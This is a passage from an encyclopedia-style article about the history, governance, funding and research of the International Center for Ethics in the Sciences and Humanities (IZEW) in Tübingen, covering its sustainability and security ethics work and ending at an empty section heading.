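# The International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW) at the University of Tübingen: history, structure and research areas

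## Why was the centre founded, and what does it mean by "ethics in the sciences"?

The International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities is a research centre at the University of Tübingen, in the south-western German state of Baden-Württemberg. It goes by its German initials, IZEW. Its staff work on moral questions that arise in research and from its use, in fields that run from genetics and nature conservation to security and artificial intelligence, and they try to do this together with the researchers concerned. (The German word *Wissenschaften* takes in the humanities and social sciences as well as the natural sciences, hence the long English name.)

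Most accounts of the centre's origins come from people who were involved in them. The fullest is an anniversary volume by Ammicht Quinn and Potthast (2015), *Ethik in den Wissenschaften*, which the centre published and partly paid for. Its fifty contributors are mainly from the centre or associated with it, so they are more reliable on what the founders wanted than on how well it worked, although several criticise the programme quite sharply.

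### The founding, 1985 to 1990

The idea for the centre took shape during the dispute over genetic engineering. In 1973 molecular biologists reported the first successful genetic engineering experiment, and some of their colleagues soon warned of unforeseeable consequences. Two years later a conference at Asilomar in California adopted graded safety rules. It was new for a research community to warn about its own work. The biologists von Schell and Skorupinski, who were among the first to write doctorates on such questions in Tübingen, recall that the same community declared the work safe once its commercial uses became clear, and that scientific societies then lobbied hard to keep molecular biologists in control of approval procedures. In West Germany they faced an environmental movement that had already fought nuclear power. The philosopher Hans Jonas was widely read there, and in *Das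 Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979) he advised people facing incalculable dangers to base their decisions on the worse forecast rather than the better one.

In Tübingen, the push for the centre came from the microbiologist Hans Zähner, who searched bacteria for new antibiotics because germs were becoming resistant to the old ones. His group isolated phosphinothricin and passed it to the chemical company Hoechst, and it became the weedkiller Basta. Zähner tried to get it back and failed. The geneticist Vera Hemleben, a co-founder of the centre, tells this story in Ammicht Quinn and Potthast's volume. According to her, the experience led him to demand that the university and the state government create an institution where people would think through such consequences beforehand.

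Hemleben had her own reasons. At a congress in Athens, Georgia, in 1978, she heard philosophers, theologians and lawyers argue about the dangers of gene technology, but no natural scientists or physicians spoke. A few years later, two men from the local health office came to her room at the university to ask whether some genetically modified bacteria were dangerous. Someone had sent them packets of the bacteria from the United States, meant to break down poisons in sewage works and polluted water.

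The university's president was open to Zähner's demand, and Dietmar Mieth, professor of theological ethics in the Catholic theology faculty, took charge of carrying it out. From 1985 he ran a discussion group for professors from almost every faculty and from two local Max Planck institutes. A philosopher, a human geneticist, a mathematician, a physicist and several microbiologists discussed genome analysis, embryo research, neurobiology, genetic engineering in agriculture and information science. Mieth remembers speakers who travelled to Tübingen without a fee after a phone call. He also remembers that the first symposium, on animal experiments, revealed deep disagreements. An international congress in 1986 went better.

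Students in biology and medicine also pushed for critical reflection on the risks and social consequences of science to have a fixed place in their subjects, and they asked to be allowed to write theoretical, interdisciplinary dissertations. The biology faculty hesitated and argued hard about it before agreeing, which meant that a biologist could take a doctorate in biology on a moral question that biology had raised.

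Mieth's circle then set up a research unit called "Ethics in the Natural Sciences", which he headed, to run projects and bring the questions into teaching. Hemleben and Mieth asked the federal research ministry to fund a project on releasing genetically modified micro-organisms into the environment. The ministry refused, saying it could hardly promote gene technology while funding work that might feed criticism of it. Hemleben rang the official responsible and told him that criticism in the philosophical sense means thinking a problem through. This persuaded him, and the ministry paid for von Schell's dissertation.

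Meanwhile Erwin Teufel, then leader of the Christian Democrats in the state parliament, backed a motion for an ethics centre. In 1987 the parliament decided to establish a research centre and two guest professorships, one for ethics in biology and one for ethics in medicine. The university founded the centre on that basis in 1990, with Mieth as its first spokesperson.

Sources disagree on when the research unit and the discussion group began. For the research unit, Hemleben and IZEW's *History of the Ethics Center* give 1986. Ammicht Quinn and Potthast, in their introduction to the same volume as Hemleben's piece, give 1987, as does the university's press office in *30 Jahre „Ethik in den Wissenschaften“* (2015). The earlier year seems more likely for the start of the work, because Hemleben writes that the unit organised the 1986 congress and that Klaus Steigleder was its coordinator from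 that year. The discussion group is easier to date, because Mieth, who organised it, and most other accounts give 1985. The exception is the library abstract for Kipke's anniversary magazine, *20 Jahre IZEW* (2010), which says the Tübingen researchers first came together in 1990, the year the centre was founded.

Sources differ on when Hemleben began chairing the Scientific Council, where the faculties' delegates sit. The University of Tübingen names her as chair in 1990, the year the centre was founded. In her own note in the anthology, she gives her term as 1996 to 2011, starting when the centre adopted its statutes. She may have held an earlier, less formal version of the post.

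### The programme

The centre calls its programme Ethics in the Sciences. Ammicht Quinn and Potthast hesitate to call this a single concept and acknowledge that it may be a mere conglomerate. Its supporters share the belief that ethical reflection across disciplines is necessary and possible, and that it should begin where the questions arise, without moralising. The staff still hold this view and, in IZEW's *The International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities*, speak of taking up responsibility "precisely where and when knowledge is created".

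A case described by the theologian and ethicist Monika Bobbert shows more clearly what this means in practice. The gynaecologists of a large hospital were considering offering operations on unborn children. They invited a paediatric surgeon with no plans to specialise in the field to give a talk. He reviewed the few existing studies with two reasons for operating in mind: to save a fetus that would otherwise die, or to reduce damage that nobody can repair after birth. He showed that treatment for most malformations can wait until birth and that the operation exposes a healthy woman to serious risks. He then listed the remaining moral questions. A medical ethicist who spoke at the same event discussed only the pregnant woman's informed consent, not whether doctors should offer her experimental surgery at all. In Bobbert's view, the surgeon, rather than the ethicist, had practised Ethics in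 the Sciences.

A research ethics committee has the narrower job of ruling on whether a given piece of research is permissible. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology from Karlsruhe who contributed to the anthology, insists that ethics cannot act as a licensing authority that certifies things as harmless or bans them. Ethicists can only say what follows, for nanoparticles in food for example, if one accepts certain assumptions and values. Whether to accept them is a matter for parliaments and public debate. Potthast describes a similar order of work in the lecture abstract *Ethik in den Wissenschaften*. Researchers first identify the points in dispute and the values beneath them, then look for a solution, as far as possible with everyone involved.

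Professional codes also differ in that doctors, engineers or social workers write them for their own profession, often believing that nobody else understands the work well enough. The educationalist Rainer Treptow replies that such self-containment has never protected a discipline from serious moral violations or unintended side effects. He thinks the centre should get people from different disciplines to argue with each other, when they would otherwise talk only to their own colleagues. He does not want it to write a master code or to collect and compare existing ones.

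Ethics in the sciences also differs from philosophy applied from outside. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels dislikes the phrase "applied ethics" because it suggests a stock of finished principles with recipes for using them. She argues that people have to understand what a new kind of organism is, biologically and philosophically, before they can ask whether the old norms fit it or need changing. Her example comes from animal ethics, where ethicists introduced the concept of the "dignity of the creature" because the existing concepts did not reach far enough.

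Mieth turned this into a procedure, which von Schell and Skorupinski describe. The researcher first clarifies the facts, then identifies the ideas of meaning and purpose at stake, and then sets out the alternatives so that others can compare them. To choose between the alternatives, she uses principles more specific than an ethical theory but more general than a verdict on the case. For the release of modified organisms, the first step shows that nobody can quantify the probability or size of the damage, so "uncertainty" is a more accurate word than "risk". The moral question then becomes whether, and on what terms, some people may impose that uncertainty on others, which leads to the political question of who takes part in the decision.

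### A worked example: germline therapy

Suppose a geneticist wants to prevent an inherited disease by altering the genes of an embryo, so that its descendants carry the change as well. The philosopher Reiner Wimmer, a founding member of the centre, argues against developing such germline therapy. His argument comes apart like this:

- **Factual premise:** Nobody can establish the therapy without experiments on human embryos, and an embryo cannot consent.
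- **Moral premise:** Experiments on human beings require the consent of the subject, and nobody may simply presume it.
- **Conclusion:** Researchers ought not to establish the therapy.

The conclusion needs both the factual and the moral premise. The factual premise is not enough because, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, no "ought" follows from statements about what is the case. The moral premise does not mention embryos or genes, so it cannot support the conclusion by itself either. Potthast and Bobbert call a conclusion of this kind a "mixed judgement".

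People from different fields can challenge different parts of Wimmer's argument. If a biologist showed that another method could replace the trials on embryos, the conclusion would no longer hold, even though nobody had changed their moral views. An ethicist might object that parents consent to treatment, and within limits to research, on behalf of small children, and ask why they may not do the same for an embryo. Wimmer could answer that objection only with a moral argument, not with a laboratory result. The question had become practical by the time the anthology appeared. Hemleben notes the news from China in April 2015 that researchers had altered the genome of human embryos, with mixed results.

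The argument also assumes that an early embryo is a human being in the sense of the moral premise. Potthast, a biologist and philosopher, discusses the phrase "clump of cells". A biologist can explain it as a description of an early stage of development, but anyone who uses it has already made research on the embryo sound acceptable. Potthast calls such cases "epistemic-moral hybrids" because they combine description and valuation. If ethicists evaluate the facts only after scientists have reported them, the evaluation may come too late, because the wording has already partly shaped the judgement. This is the strongest reason in the anthology for scientists and ethicists to work together from the start.

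Even establishing the facts is difficult. A senior burns specialist told Bobbert that a hospital ethics committee had twice given wrong recommendations on his cases, and she gathered from his account that its non-medical members had trusted a single doctor's assessment. At a meeting of ethicists in 2006, she heard two stem-cell researchers promise treatments for a great many diseases. A neuroscientist from a neighbouring field who had no stake in the research had read the same studies and expected results within five to ten years for Parkinson's disease and paraplegia at most.

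Uta Eser encountered the gap between the disciplines in nature conservation. Ecologists hoped philosophers would tell them why a site deserved protection, while environmental philosophers, especially in the United States, drew their reasons from ecology. Neither could help with the many species and landscapes that exist only because people farmed or shaped the land, since naturalness is no reason to protect them. She wrote her doctoral thesis on the value judgements in conservation, and the biology faculty accepted it.

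### Doubts from inside

Eser also describes most plainly how this can hurt a career. She holds a doctorate in natural sciences for a thesis on value judgements, which in her experience qualifies her for a career in neither biology nor philosophy. Interdisciplinary centres are common now, but professorships mostly belong to faculties. A colleague who had become a professor once asked her, seriously, whether she was religious, because he could not see why else an intelligent person would do ethics. Her solution is to look beyond the university, to public bodies, schools and conservation groups that want ethical advice, and she has worked as a freelance environmental ethicist since 2015. This can help individuals, but universities can still train people between disciplines and then have no posts for them.

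Marcus Düwell, who coordinated the centre from 1993 to 2001, thinks ethics is still a foreign body in academic life. Scientists make value judgements all the time, he writes, but few regard examining them as part of science, and this has barely changed in twenty-five years. He argues that science as a whole is part of the human attempt to understand ourselves and find our bearings, so it already includes questions about what we ought to do. This is a good argument for people who share his view of science, but he admits that most of the profession does not yet share it.

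Mieth fears that ethics becomes shallower as it spreads, because the more councils and commissions take up the word, the less expertise their members tend to have. Christof Mandry makes a related point with a pun on the German word *entsorgen*, which means to dispose of waste but literally means to relieve someone of a worry. Once a society has an ethics council, it hands its worries to the council, which turns them into something politicians can use and puts the awkward parts in a minority opinion. Mieth wants academics to defend high standards and to start the debate within the individual sciences. Mandry wants ethicists to keep listening to protest movements, as their field came partly from the circles around them.

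The geographer Birgit Kröber, who joined the staff in 2014, reports a suspicion that some outside partners want a stamp saying "ethically harmless". She answers that her colleagues ask their questions in the middle of the research and keep asking why. Her answer describes an attitude, but the anthology contains little information about how often such questions have changed or stopped a project.

Julia Dietrich goes furthest and proposes an "ethics of ethics". She argues that reflecting is itself an act, which takes time and money and can do harm. Years of debate about reproductive medicine, for example, may have led the public to see women's decisions as morally suspect. Pain medicine, which concerns millions of people, gets far less attention from ethicists. She asks for criteria to decide which questions matter most, but leaves drafting them to later work.

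### How the programme took hold

When Düwell arrived in March 1990, the centre had a handful of people in four rooms. The first big step came a year later, when the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of basic research, approved a graduate college on "Ethics in the Sciences". The college trained doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on this shared theme, and more than twenty professors from ten faculties took part. It closed in September 2001 after the maximum nine years of funding. IZEW counts 18 dissertations and postdoctoral theses from it.

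Reviewers examined the centre in 1992, approved of its structure, which several faculties share, and recommended turning the two guest professorships into full chairs. Engels took up the chair for ethics in the biosciences in April 1996. By her account it was the first in Germany dedicated to that subject, and it belonged to biology, so biology students could take bioethics as a main subject. In 1998 Urban Wiesing, a physician and philosopher, took the chair for ethics in medicine, in the medical faculty. Creating these chairs probably did more for the founders' idea than any other early step, because it gave ethics permanent posts inside the disciplines concerned.

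In 2001 the programme expanded beyond laboratory scientists to trainee teachers. Wimmer and Dietrich had developed a course in ethics and philosophy for them, known as the EPG, and tried it out at the centre. Baden-Württemberg then made it compulsory for everyone training to teach at a *Gymnasium*, the academic type of secondary school. Elena Schilling, a student who worked at the centre from 2013 to 2015, wanted to keep the course but found it too far from school life. She feared that students required to sit through seminars on Kant might lose all interest in ethics. She also noticed that many students discovered the centre only when they came looking for a library book.

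A second DFG graduate college, "Bioethics", ran under Engels from January 2004 to the end of 2013, with nine years of full funding and one to wind down. It supported 51 doctoral and 11 postdoctoral researchers, who worked mainly on genetics and the neurosciences. From 2007 their overall theme was how human beings reshape themselves through biotechnology. Mieth adds that historians of bioethics, at the close of a DFG project in March 2015, singled out the number of Tübingen graduates who had become ethics professors elsewhere. He is reporting praise for a centre he founded, but the anthology's contributor notes partly support the claim, since the posts they list include chairs in Utrecht, Frankfurt and Bochum.

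The centre was first called the ZEW, but an economics institute in Mannheim was already using those initials, and the state's science ministry asked for different ones. The centre added "Interfaculty" to its name and became the IZEW. People kept getting the word wrong, and the English version, "interdepartmental", did not catch on. In 2009 the centre replaced it with "international", which kept the initials. It chose the word partly because its contacts abroad had grown and partly, as Ammicht Quinn and Potthast admit, to state where it wanted to go.

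## Who runs the centre, and who pays for it?

All seven faculties of the university support the centre, which does not belong to any one of them. Each faculty sends one delegate to the Scientific Council. According to IZEW's annual review, the *2025 Jahresrückblick*, the council elects a board of three, which leads the centre and picks one or two of its own members as spokespersons.

### The council and the faculties

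Three professorships come with a seat on the council: ethics, theory and history of the biosciences; ethics in medicine; and globalisation and business ethics. The centre's staff elect two representatives, and elected professors fill the remaining seats. In 2025 the council had sixteen members and was chaired by the media scholar Tanja Thomas. Engels, Hemleben and Mieth are honorary members.

The board members in 2025 were Potthast, Wiesing and the media ethicist Jessica Heesen. All three also sit on the council that elects the board, and Heesen and Potthast each head one of the centre's six research groups. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small institution, but it means that an outside check on the board has to come mainly from people who work elsewhere in the university, such as the lawyer Martin Nettesheim or the geneticist Olaf Rieß.

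The English names are confusing because IZEW calls the Scientific Council the "Advisory Board" on its page *Organization*, although it also has a separate International Advisory Board. On the same page, it apparently counts the biosciences chair twice, under its old and new names.

Twenty years earlier, the centre had only five supporting faculties. IZEW's *Jahresbericht 2004* (2005) lists them as Protestant theology, Catholic theology, medicine, philosophy and history, and biology. Today's seven, listed in the organisation chart of IZEW's *2019 Ein Rückblick*, are the two theologies, medicine, law, the humanities, economics and social sciences, and mathematics and natural sciences. The difference is partly due to the university reorganising its faculties. Biology, for instance, had its own faculty in 2004 and now belongs to the faculty of mathematics and natural sciences.

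The law and economics faculties gained a formal share in the centre only after 2004, but their professors were already involved. Two lawyers and an economist sat on the council that year to widen its range, and one of the lawyers, Kristian Kühl, was also on the board. The centre's institutional backing has therefore probably changed more than the range of people discussing its work.

### The spokespersons

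Mieth, a theologian, led the centre until November 2001, and Engels, a philosopher, followed him. In January 2011 she handed over to Wiesing, the professor of medical ethics. According to IZEW's history, Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist from the Catholic theology faculty, and Thomas Potthast, who now holds the biosciences chair, took over from him in December 2014.

Their joint leadership ended in November 2023, when Ammicht Quinn retired. According to IZEW's *2023 Jahresrückblick*, the council elected Heesen to the board alongside Potthast and Wiesing, and the board made Potthast sole spokesperson. The review dates this election to October 2024, evidently a mistake for 2023, since Heesen took her seat in November 2023. Potthast alone signed the centre's third newsletter of 2023 (IZEW, 2023). Ammicht Quinn kept a seat on the council and gave her farewell lecture in July 2024. The board did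 not change in 2024 or 2025.

The centre tends to draw its leaders from people who already have ties to it. The staff directory of April 2005 lists Potthast as one of two scientific coordinators and Ammicht Quinn as a member of a project for trainee teachers. Wiesing was on the board then and still is. Cordula Brand, then a doctoral researcher in the bioethics graduate college, now helps to run the office, and Simon Meisch, then a student assistant, now leads several education projects. Such people know the programme well, which matters more at an interdisciplinary centre than at most others, but they are less likely than newcomers to question how it works.

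### Advisers, office and library

The International Advisory Board, which first met in 2010, is meant to bring in outside views. It proposes international activities, puts the centre in touch with others and advises on its concept and structure, but has no part in electing the centre's leadership. In 2025 it had six members, from universities and ethics centres in Ireland, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Estonia and France. The membership has become more academic since Thomas Gauly, who ran an advisory firm in Frankfurt, left in the summer of 2024. Some members also take part in the centre's work. In 2025, Matthias Kaiser of the University of Bergen joined two workshops on the skills people need to give ethical advice to public authorities.

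Two scientific coordinators, Brand and Marcel Vondermaßen, run the office with two administrators. The coordinators pass information between the council, the board and the staff, look after projects, organise events and help win third-party funding, which is money for individual projects from ministries, foundations or research councils. They also teach and do research.

The library holds about 51,000 documents: 12,700 books and 38,300 articles and book chapters. IZEW calls it one of the largest special libraries in its field. In early 2005 it had just over 24,000 documents, so it doubled within fifteen years. The annual reviews have given the same figures since 2019, so either the collection has almost stopped growing or nobody has updated them.

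In 2005 the librarians shelved books by problem rather than academic discipline, so a reader interested in genetically modified crops would find the biology, law and philosophy together. They also collected newsletters and magazines from professional bodies, self-help groups and social movements, which university libraries often lack. Visitors could read the books there but not borrow them.

The centre also hosts the university's Competence Center for Sustainable Development, which Potthast heads. The Competence Center brings together students, researchers and administrators who want to make the university more sustainable.

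### Where the money comes from

From 2010 to 2019, 78.9 per cent of the centre's funding came from third parties and 21.1 per cent from the university, according to IZEW. IZEW does not give the sums in euros or break the shares down further, so it is unclear whether the university's share includes the salaries of professors such as Wiesing, whose chair belongs to a faculty.

The staff has grown, though the figures are not quite comparable. The April 2005 directory lists about fifty people, not counting the board and council. Nineteen of them were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in or attached to the bioethics graduate college. IZEW reports more than sixty colleagues and more than thirty projects for 2019.

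The 2025 project list, which has 31 entries, gives a better idea of who the funders are. In the table, each entry counts once, whatever its size, under the funder that IZEW lists for it. Projects that the university pays for jointly with partner institutions count under the university, as does one that its school of education supports.

| Funder | Projects in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Federal research ministry (BMFTR, formerly BMBF) | 12 |
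| University of Tübingen, alone or with partners | 8 |
| Science ministry of Baden-Württemberg | 3 |
| Baden-Württemberg Foundation | 2 |
| German Research Foundation (DFG) | 2 |
| ZOERR, the state's repository for open teaching materials | 2 |
| Hector Foundation | 1 |
| European Union (Erasmus+) | 1 |

This is a count of projects rather than money, so a technology project that employs researchers for three years counts the same as a series of workshops. Still, the federal ministry is clearly the most important outside funder, and no company appears in the list.

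Three of the university's eight projects, including the sustainability centre, receive money from the Excellence Strategy, a programme in which the federal and state governments reward selected universities. This funding should continue for some time, because Tübingen kept its University of Excellence status in March 2026 and its next seven-year funding period begins in 2027, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen once more selected as a University of Excellence* (2026). It is unclear how much of the money reaches the ethics centre.

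IZEW's *2024 Jahresrückblick* has 46 entries. Excluding one duplicate and three entries without project funding leaves 42 funded projects, compared with 31 in 2025. Some of this drop may only reflect stricter listing, since the 2024 list also includes a podcast and two working groups. That is a less likely explanation for the fall in federal projects from sixteen to twelve, because six left the list and only two new ones joined it. Four of the twelve federal projects on the 2025 list held their closing events that year. One year is too short to call this a decline, but it shows how quickly the centre has to replace projects that end.

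### What project money does to jobs and topics

German law lets a university limit a researcher's contract to the length of a project if outside money mainly pays for the post. IZEW gets nearly four fifths of its funding from outside, so it will find it hard to offer many people permanent work. Its reviews include thanks to departing staff but don't say why they left, so it is unclear from them how often the end of a grant is the cause. Five research staff left in 2024. Those who left in 2025 included two researchers who had helped to organise the closing conference of a federally funded project on sustainability at universities. Some of the people who left may have moved to better posts.

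Even the library has depended on grants. From 2000 to 2003 the federal research ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg paid for a documentation unit on the ethics of biotechnology, which catalogued the literature and put it online. When that grant ended, the state's science ministry funded the unit for 2004 and 2005 only. Short-term grants suit a catalogue badly, because it must be kept up to date to be useful.

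The three unfunded entries of 2024 were the centre's research colloquium, a teaching project and a master's module on food and agriculture. They give an idea of what the centre can keep up without project money.

The effect on topics is less direct. Of the twelve federal projects in 2025, the centre led the consortium in only two, one on sustainability at universities and one on care during the pandemic. In the other ten it was a partner or ran a sub-project, on topics such as eye tracking, web analytics, police use of AI and the water supply. The partners in such a consortium agree on a subject that the ministry wants to fund, and the ethicists are one of several groups choosing it. The DFG mostly lets researchers propose their own subjects. It paid for both graduate colleges, but in 2025 it supported only two projects, one on surveillance images in video games and one on a database of Japanese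 visual media.

A defender of the centre could reply that the founders wanted this. Ethicists who work inside other people's research have to go where that research is, and they can still decide which consortia to join. That is a fair answer for any single project, but less so for the programme as a whole, because a moral question that no ministry has a budget for may never become a project. Fear of criticism nearly cost Hemleben and Mieth their grant from the same ministry.

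It has since become more relaxed. Until February 2019 the ministry funded a project called INTEGRAM, in which the centre's staff critically examined how the ministry's own programme for human-machine interaction brings ethics into technology development. The staff also helped to build the ministry's network for such research, so they were partly insiders. Nothing in IZEW's annual reviews suggests that a funder has ever changed a finding, but an annual review is an unlikely place to report it.

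### A professorship for innovation ethics

A new full professorship, advertised in November 2024, could make the centre a little less dependent on grants. Unlike the first two ethics chairs, the post is at the centre itself. IZEW's *Professorship (W3) "Ethics of scientific and technological innovation"* (2024) lists bionics, human-machine interaction, artificial intelligence and sustainability as examples of topics to study. The new professor should relate them to human autonomy and to the question of who is responsible when many people and institutions contribute to a result.

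The advertisement also requires experience of working with natural scientists and with civil society, and some knowledge of the philosophy of science. The person appointed will teach nine hours a week during the semester, sit on the centre's committees and answer questions from across the university about the ethical and cultural aspects of new technologies. Applicants must also submit a plan of no more than three pages for bringing ethical reflection on innovation into the university.

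Applicants for the senior post also had to show a strong record of winning third-party funding. The university is therefore paying for the post partly in the hope that its holder will bring in more project money, which would create more jobs but probably not more permanent ones.

Eight candidates for the post presented their work on 19 and 20 May 2025, at an event that included the centre's staff. IZEW names no appointee in its review of that year, and no one in the post is on the council or the list of new colleagues. The post was probably still vacant at the end of 2025, two years after Ammicht Quinn's retirement.

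## What does it study in nature, security and education?

Three of the centre's six research groups deal with nature, security and education. A fourth, led by Mone Spindler, works on a method that many of the centre's technology projects use.

### Nature and sustainable development

Potthast's group works on what people owe to nature and to future generations, and on what this means for science. Some of its subjects, such as genetic modification, go back to the centre's beginnings. In 2025, Potthast and Leonie Bossert wrote an ethical analysis of the genetic modification of wild organisms, which IZEW lists as a publication of the Federal Agency for Nature Conservation. Much of the group's recent work, though, is about universities.

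Potthast and Brand's (2024) introduction to a special issue of the journal *GAIA*, *Sustainable development and ethics of science*, shows why. Like the United Nations, they understand sustainable development as justice within and between generations that respects ecological limits. Scientists have long disputed whether they may make value judgements in pursuit of such a goal. Potthast and Brand find it helpful to combine factual and moral premises carefully in a "mixed judgement", like Wimmer's on germline therapy.

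Potthast and Brand then connect sustainability and the ethics of science in both directions. Sustainability researchers increasingly work with people outside the university, which may require different ethical standards from laboratory work. Ethicists may notice moral questions that sustainability researchers have neglected, such as how far a university may interfere in its members' habits. What a biologist eats, or whether she flies to a conference, used to be a private matter, and Potthast and Brand ask what good reasons there could be for the university to get involved. They want people to decide this case by case, with everyone taking part and the ethical reasons stated openly.

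Teaching raises a similar difficulty, because a lecturer who wants students to support sustainability goals is steering their views, while a university education should also teach them to think for themselves. Potthast and Brand call this a tension and do not resolve it.

In the same issue, Cristian Timmermann and Verina Wild describe university hospitals where sustainability measures stall even though staff agree they are necessary. KuNaH researchers studied this gap between agreement and practice in a project on "cultures of sustainability" at universities. The German Rectors' Conference had recommended such a culture in 2018. According to the science news service idw's *Global study on cultures of sustainability at universities published* (2025), universities liked the idea, but hardly anyone had studied how firmly sustainability was established in them.

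The federal research ministry funded KuNaH, a project on sustainability at universities, which ran from October 2022 to December 2025. Tübingen coordinated it, and its partners were universities in Berlin, Eberswalde and Lüneburg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. One part of the team worked out what "culture of sustainability" means and how to study it, while another tried out changes in everyday university life, according to IZEW's *Culture of sustainability at universities (KuNaH)*.

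Holst and Singer-Brodowski (2025), in *Kultur(en) der Nachhaltigkeit*, distinguish three layers of a university's culture: visible features such as buildings and routines; the values and norms of its members; and assumptions that people rarely notice they hold. Sustainability has become part of the culture when anyone who ignores it has to explain why, whereas at most universities the person who proposes the greener option has to argue for it.

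The team also searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles in English. Most of the articles they found were published after 2018, and most were case studies, with little systematic comparison between universities. Few authors clearly separated the culture a university has from the culture it ought to have. This is a serious weakness, because a researcher who confuses the two can easily mistake a university's stated ambitions for its habits. The team concluded that change depends on rules, incentives and middle managers as well as on leadership, and that it is never finished.

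In *Kulturen der Nachhaltigkeit an Hochschulen*, Potthast (2025) counts ten practical experiments across the project. Tübingen carried out two of them. The first began at a meeting open to all members of the university, where participants named mental health as an important topic. The university already offered a good deal of help, but it was scattered across many places, so staff from student and occupational health services built a website that brings it together and ran a campaign called "6 ways to wellbeing – what are yours?".

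In *Wellbeing@Uni-Tübingen*, Betz, Weynand and Potthast report that the subject then came up in talks about the university's sustainability strategy and that the health services now work together more closely. They do not report whether more people found help or felt better. The link to sustainability is also rather loose. They justify it by noting that health is one of the United Nations' development goals and, in a way, a precondition for acting sustainably.

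The second experiment was a seminar that six universities taught together, with three shared online sessions led by the student organisation netzwerk n. Betz, Weynand and Potthast report in *Hochschulübergreifendes Seminar* that almost all the students changed their understanding of sustainability, mainly by paying more attention to its social side. The students also tried small interventions at their own universities and learned about the bureaucratic obstacles there. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the organisers evaluated their own course and did not report the number of participants.

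Holst and Singer-Brodowski also raise the most difficult question about the project, which is who gave anyone the right to change a university's culture. They immediately ask who gave anyone the right to establish the present one. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats existing habits as neutral, but it does not give the project a mandate. A university senate could do that by voting on a strategy, which is roughly what the Tübingen researchers now hope for. In a follow-up project for 2026 and 2027, they want to make a culture of sustainability an explicit aim of the university's strategy. IZEW's *Culture of sustainability at universities* also announces a self-assessment tool and "attachés" who promote the idea at their own institutions.

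They will probably need more than tools. Fraunhofer ISI's *Ergebnistagung der Fördermaßnahme „Transformationspfade für nachhaltige Hochschulen“* (2026), an outside synthesis of all the projects in the same funding programme, identifies resources, governance and the science system as the main challenges. A single university controls only some of these.

The Competence Center for Sustainable Development, which opened in 2013, does much of the practical work at Tübingen. The university had taken its first steps towards sustainability in 2009, mostly because of student initiatives. The University of Tübingen's *Milestones of Sustainable Development* records an innovation fund that supported 58 projects in teaching, research and operations between 2013 and 2025. The Competence Center's staff also run the *Studium Oecologicum*, a programme of courses for students of every subject. One of its courses,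 on fair-trade chocolate, won first place in a state teaching competition in 2022. In 2025 the staff held workshops on making laboratories and conferences greener.

On 20 July 2026 the German UNESCO Commission and the federal education ministry gave the Competence Center a National Award for Education for Sustainable Development. It was one of 30 recipients, according to IZEW's *National Award* (2026). The centre had also won awards in 2016 and in 2019, when it was one of 100 recipients. Because the prize is for education, it is good evidence of the centre's reputation for teaching, but it doesn't show that the university's emissions have fallen.

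### Security

Marco Krüger's group works on security ethics and mainly asks whose security a measure protects and who loses freedom, privacy or fair treatment because of it. The question came out of work that Regina Ammicht Quinn began in the 2000s on scanners and cameras.

The earliest known piece is an advisory report by Ammicht Quinn and Pabst (2007) on TeraSec, a project to find explosives with terahertz radiation, which passes through clothes, paper and plastic. The developers wanted one device to check nearby objects, such as letters, and another to detect threats on a person up to about twenty metres away. Ammicht Quinn and Pabst pointed out that the technology can combine checks on people with control over whole spaces. The difference matters morally because travellers know when a guard pats them down, but may not know when someone looks under their clothes from twenty metres away.

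A larger project on the same technology, THEBEN, had begun by November 2007 and ended in December 2010. IZEW's *THEBEN* describes it as work on security ethics, both in theory and in the development and use of particular devices. Ammicht Quinn, Rampp and colleagues (2011) published the project's final report, *THEBEN Terahertz-Detektionssysteme*.

The federal research ministry funded the follow-up, KRETA, which dealt with people whose bodies differ from what a scanner's designers expect. IZEW's *Body Scanners* describes the issue as one of inclusion and exclusion, and so of the relationship between security and justice. Someone with a prosthesis may have to explain it to strangers before every flight. Better privacy software would not necessarily help, because the unfairness lies in who has to explain themselves. KRETA's researchers asked how a security measure distributes its burdens, whereas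 the usual debate weighs security against everyone's freedom.

Ammicht Quinn also led MuViT, a project on cameras that recognise patterns and follow people automatically. It ran from May 2010 to September 2013, and the other partners, according to the University of Potsdam, were the universities of Potsdam, Freiburg and Würzburg. The four universities contributed ethics, sociology, social psychology and law. According to the project's handbook, *Intelligente Videoüberwachung*, they accompanied several technical projects during development, funded by the federal programme for civil security research. The researchers warned that if nobody considered the ethical and legal questions, commercial interests could spread security measures into more and more areas of life without anyone taking account of the harm to society. They did not offer instructions for introducing such cameras correctly, which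 would have assumed that the cameras should be introduced.

By the mid-2010s, the security research had moved from scanner images to the inferences algorithms make. IZEW's *Completed Projects of the Research Focus Technology Ethics* describes SmartSec, a 2015 case study on security systems that use data about whole populations. The researchers examined the danger of automated discrimination and whether people could challenge decisions that an algorithm had helped make.

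Baur-Ahrens and Krüger of the SmartSec team concluded in *‚Smart Security‘ an Flughäfen* that "smart security" at airports does not improve security but increases profits and the social costs for travellers. The head of the airlines' association IATA had complained in 2011 that the industry spent 7.4 billion dollars a year on security while passengers saw only hassle. The industry then promoted smart security as a way to make airports safer, more efficient and more pleasant at once.

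The group has since studied fairness in urban security and in disasters. In 2017 Ammicht Quinn, Friedrich Gabel and two colleagues published guidelines for distributing security fairly in a city. The guidelines contain criteria for judging security measures, an overview of the kinds of justice involved and practical questions for planners, according to IZEW's *Completed Projects at the Research Focus Security Ethics*. The team added extensions on rural areas, disasters, people with disabilities and public participation.

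Gabel combined the disaster and disability themes in his 2025 dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He asks which conflicts of values hinder disaster managers from properly considering disabled people, and where planners could start to address these conflicts. For example, a sports hall is quick to open as an emergency shelter and holds many people, but someone who depends on a ventilator or cannot bear noise may be unable to stay there. If planners prepare only for the average evacuee, they save time for most people but leave some without protection.

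In the KAI project, paid for from the university's excellence funds, Gabel wants to identify these needs in more detail. He is talking to disabled self-advocates and emergency workers about problems during disasters and in shelters. According to IZEW's April newsletter (2026), the project aims to provide a basis for uniform standards and was still at an early stage. Gabel has also co-written a guide to ethical reflection for civil protection workers.

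Like KRETA, KAI deals with people whom security planners tend to forget. But disabled people mostly need more from the state in a disaster, whereas at the airport they needed it to intrude less. Krüger has brought this wider view of security into politics as a permanent member of the Baden-Württemberg parliament's commission on a crisis-proof society.

### Education

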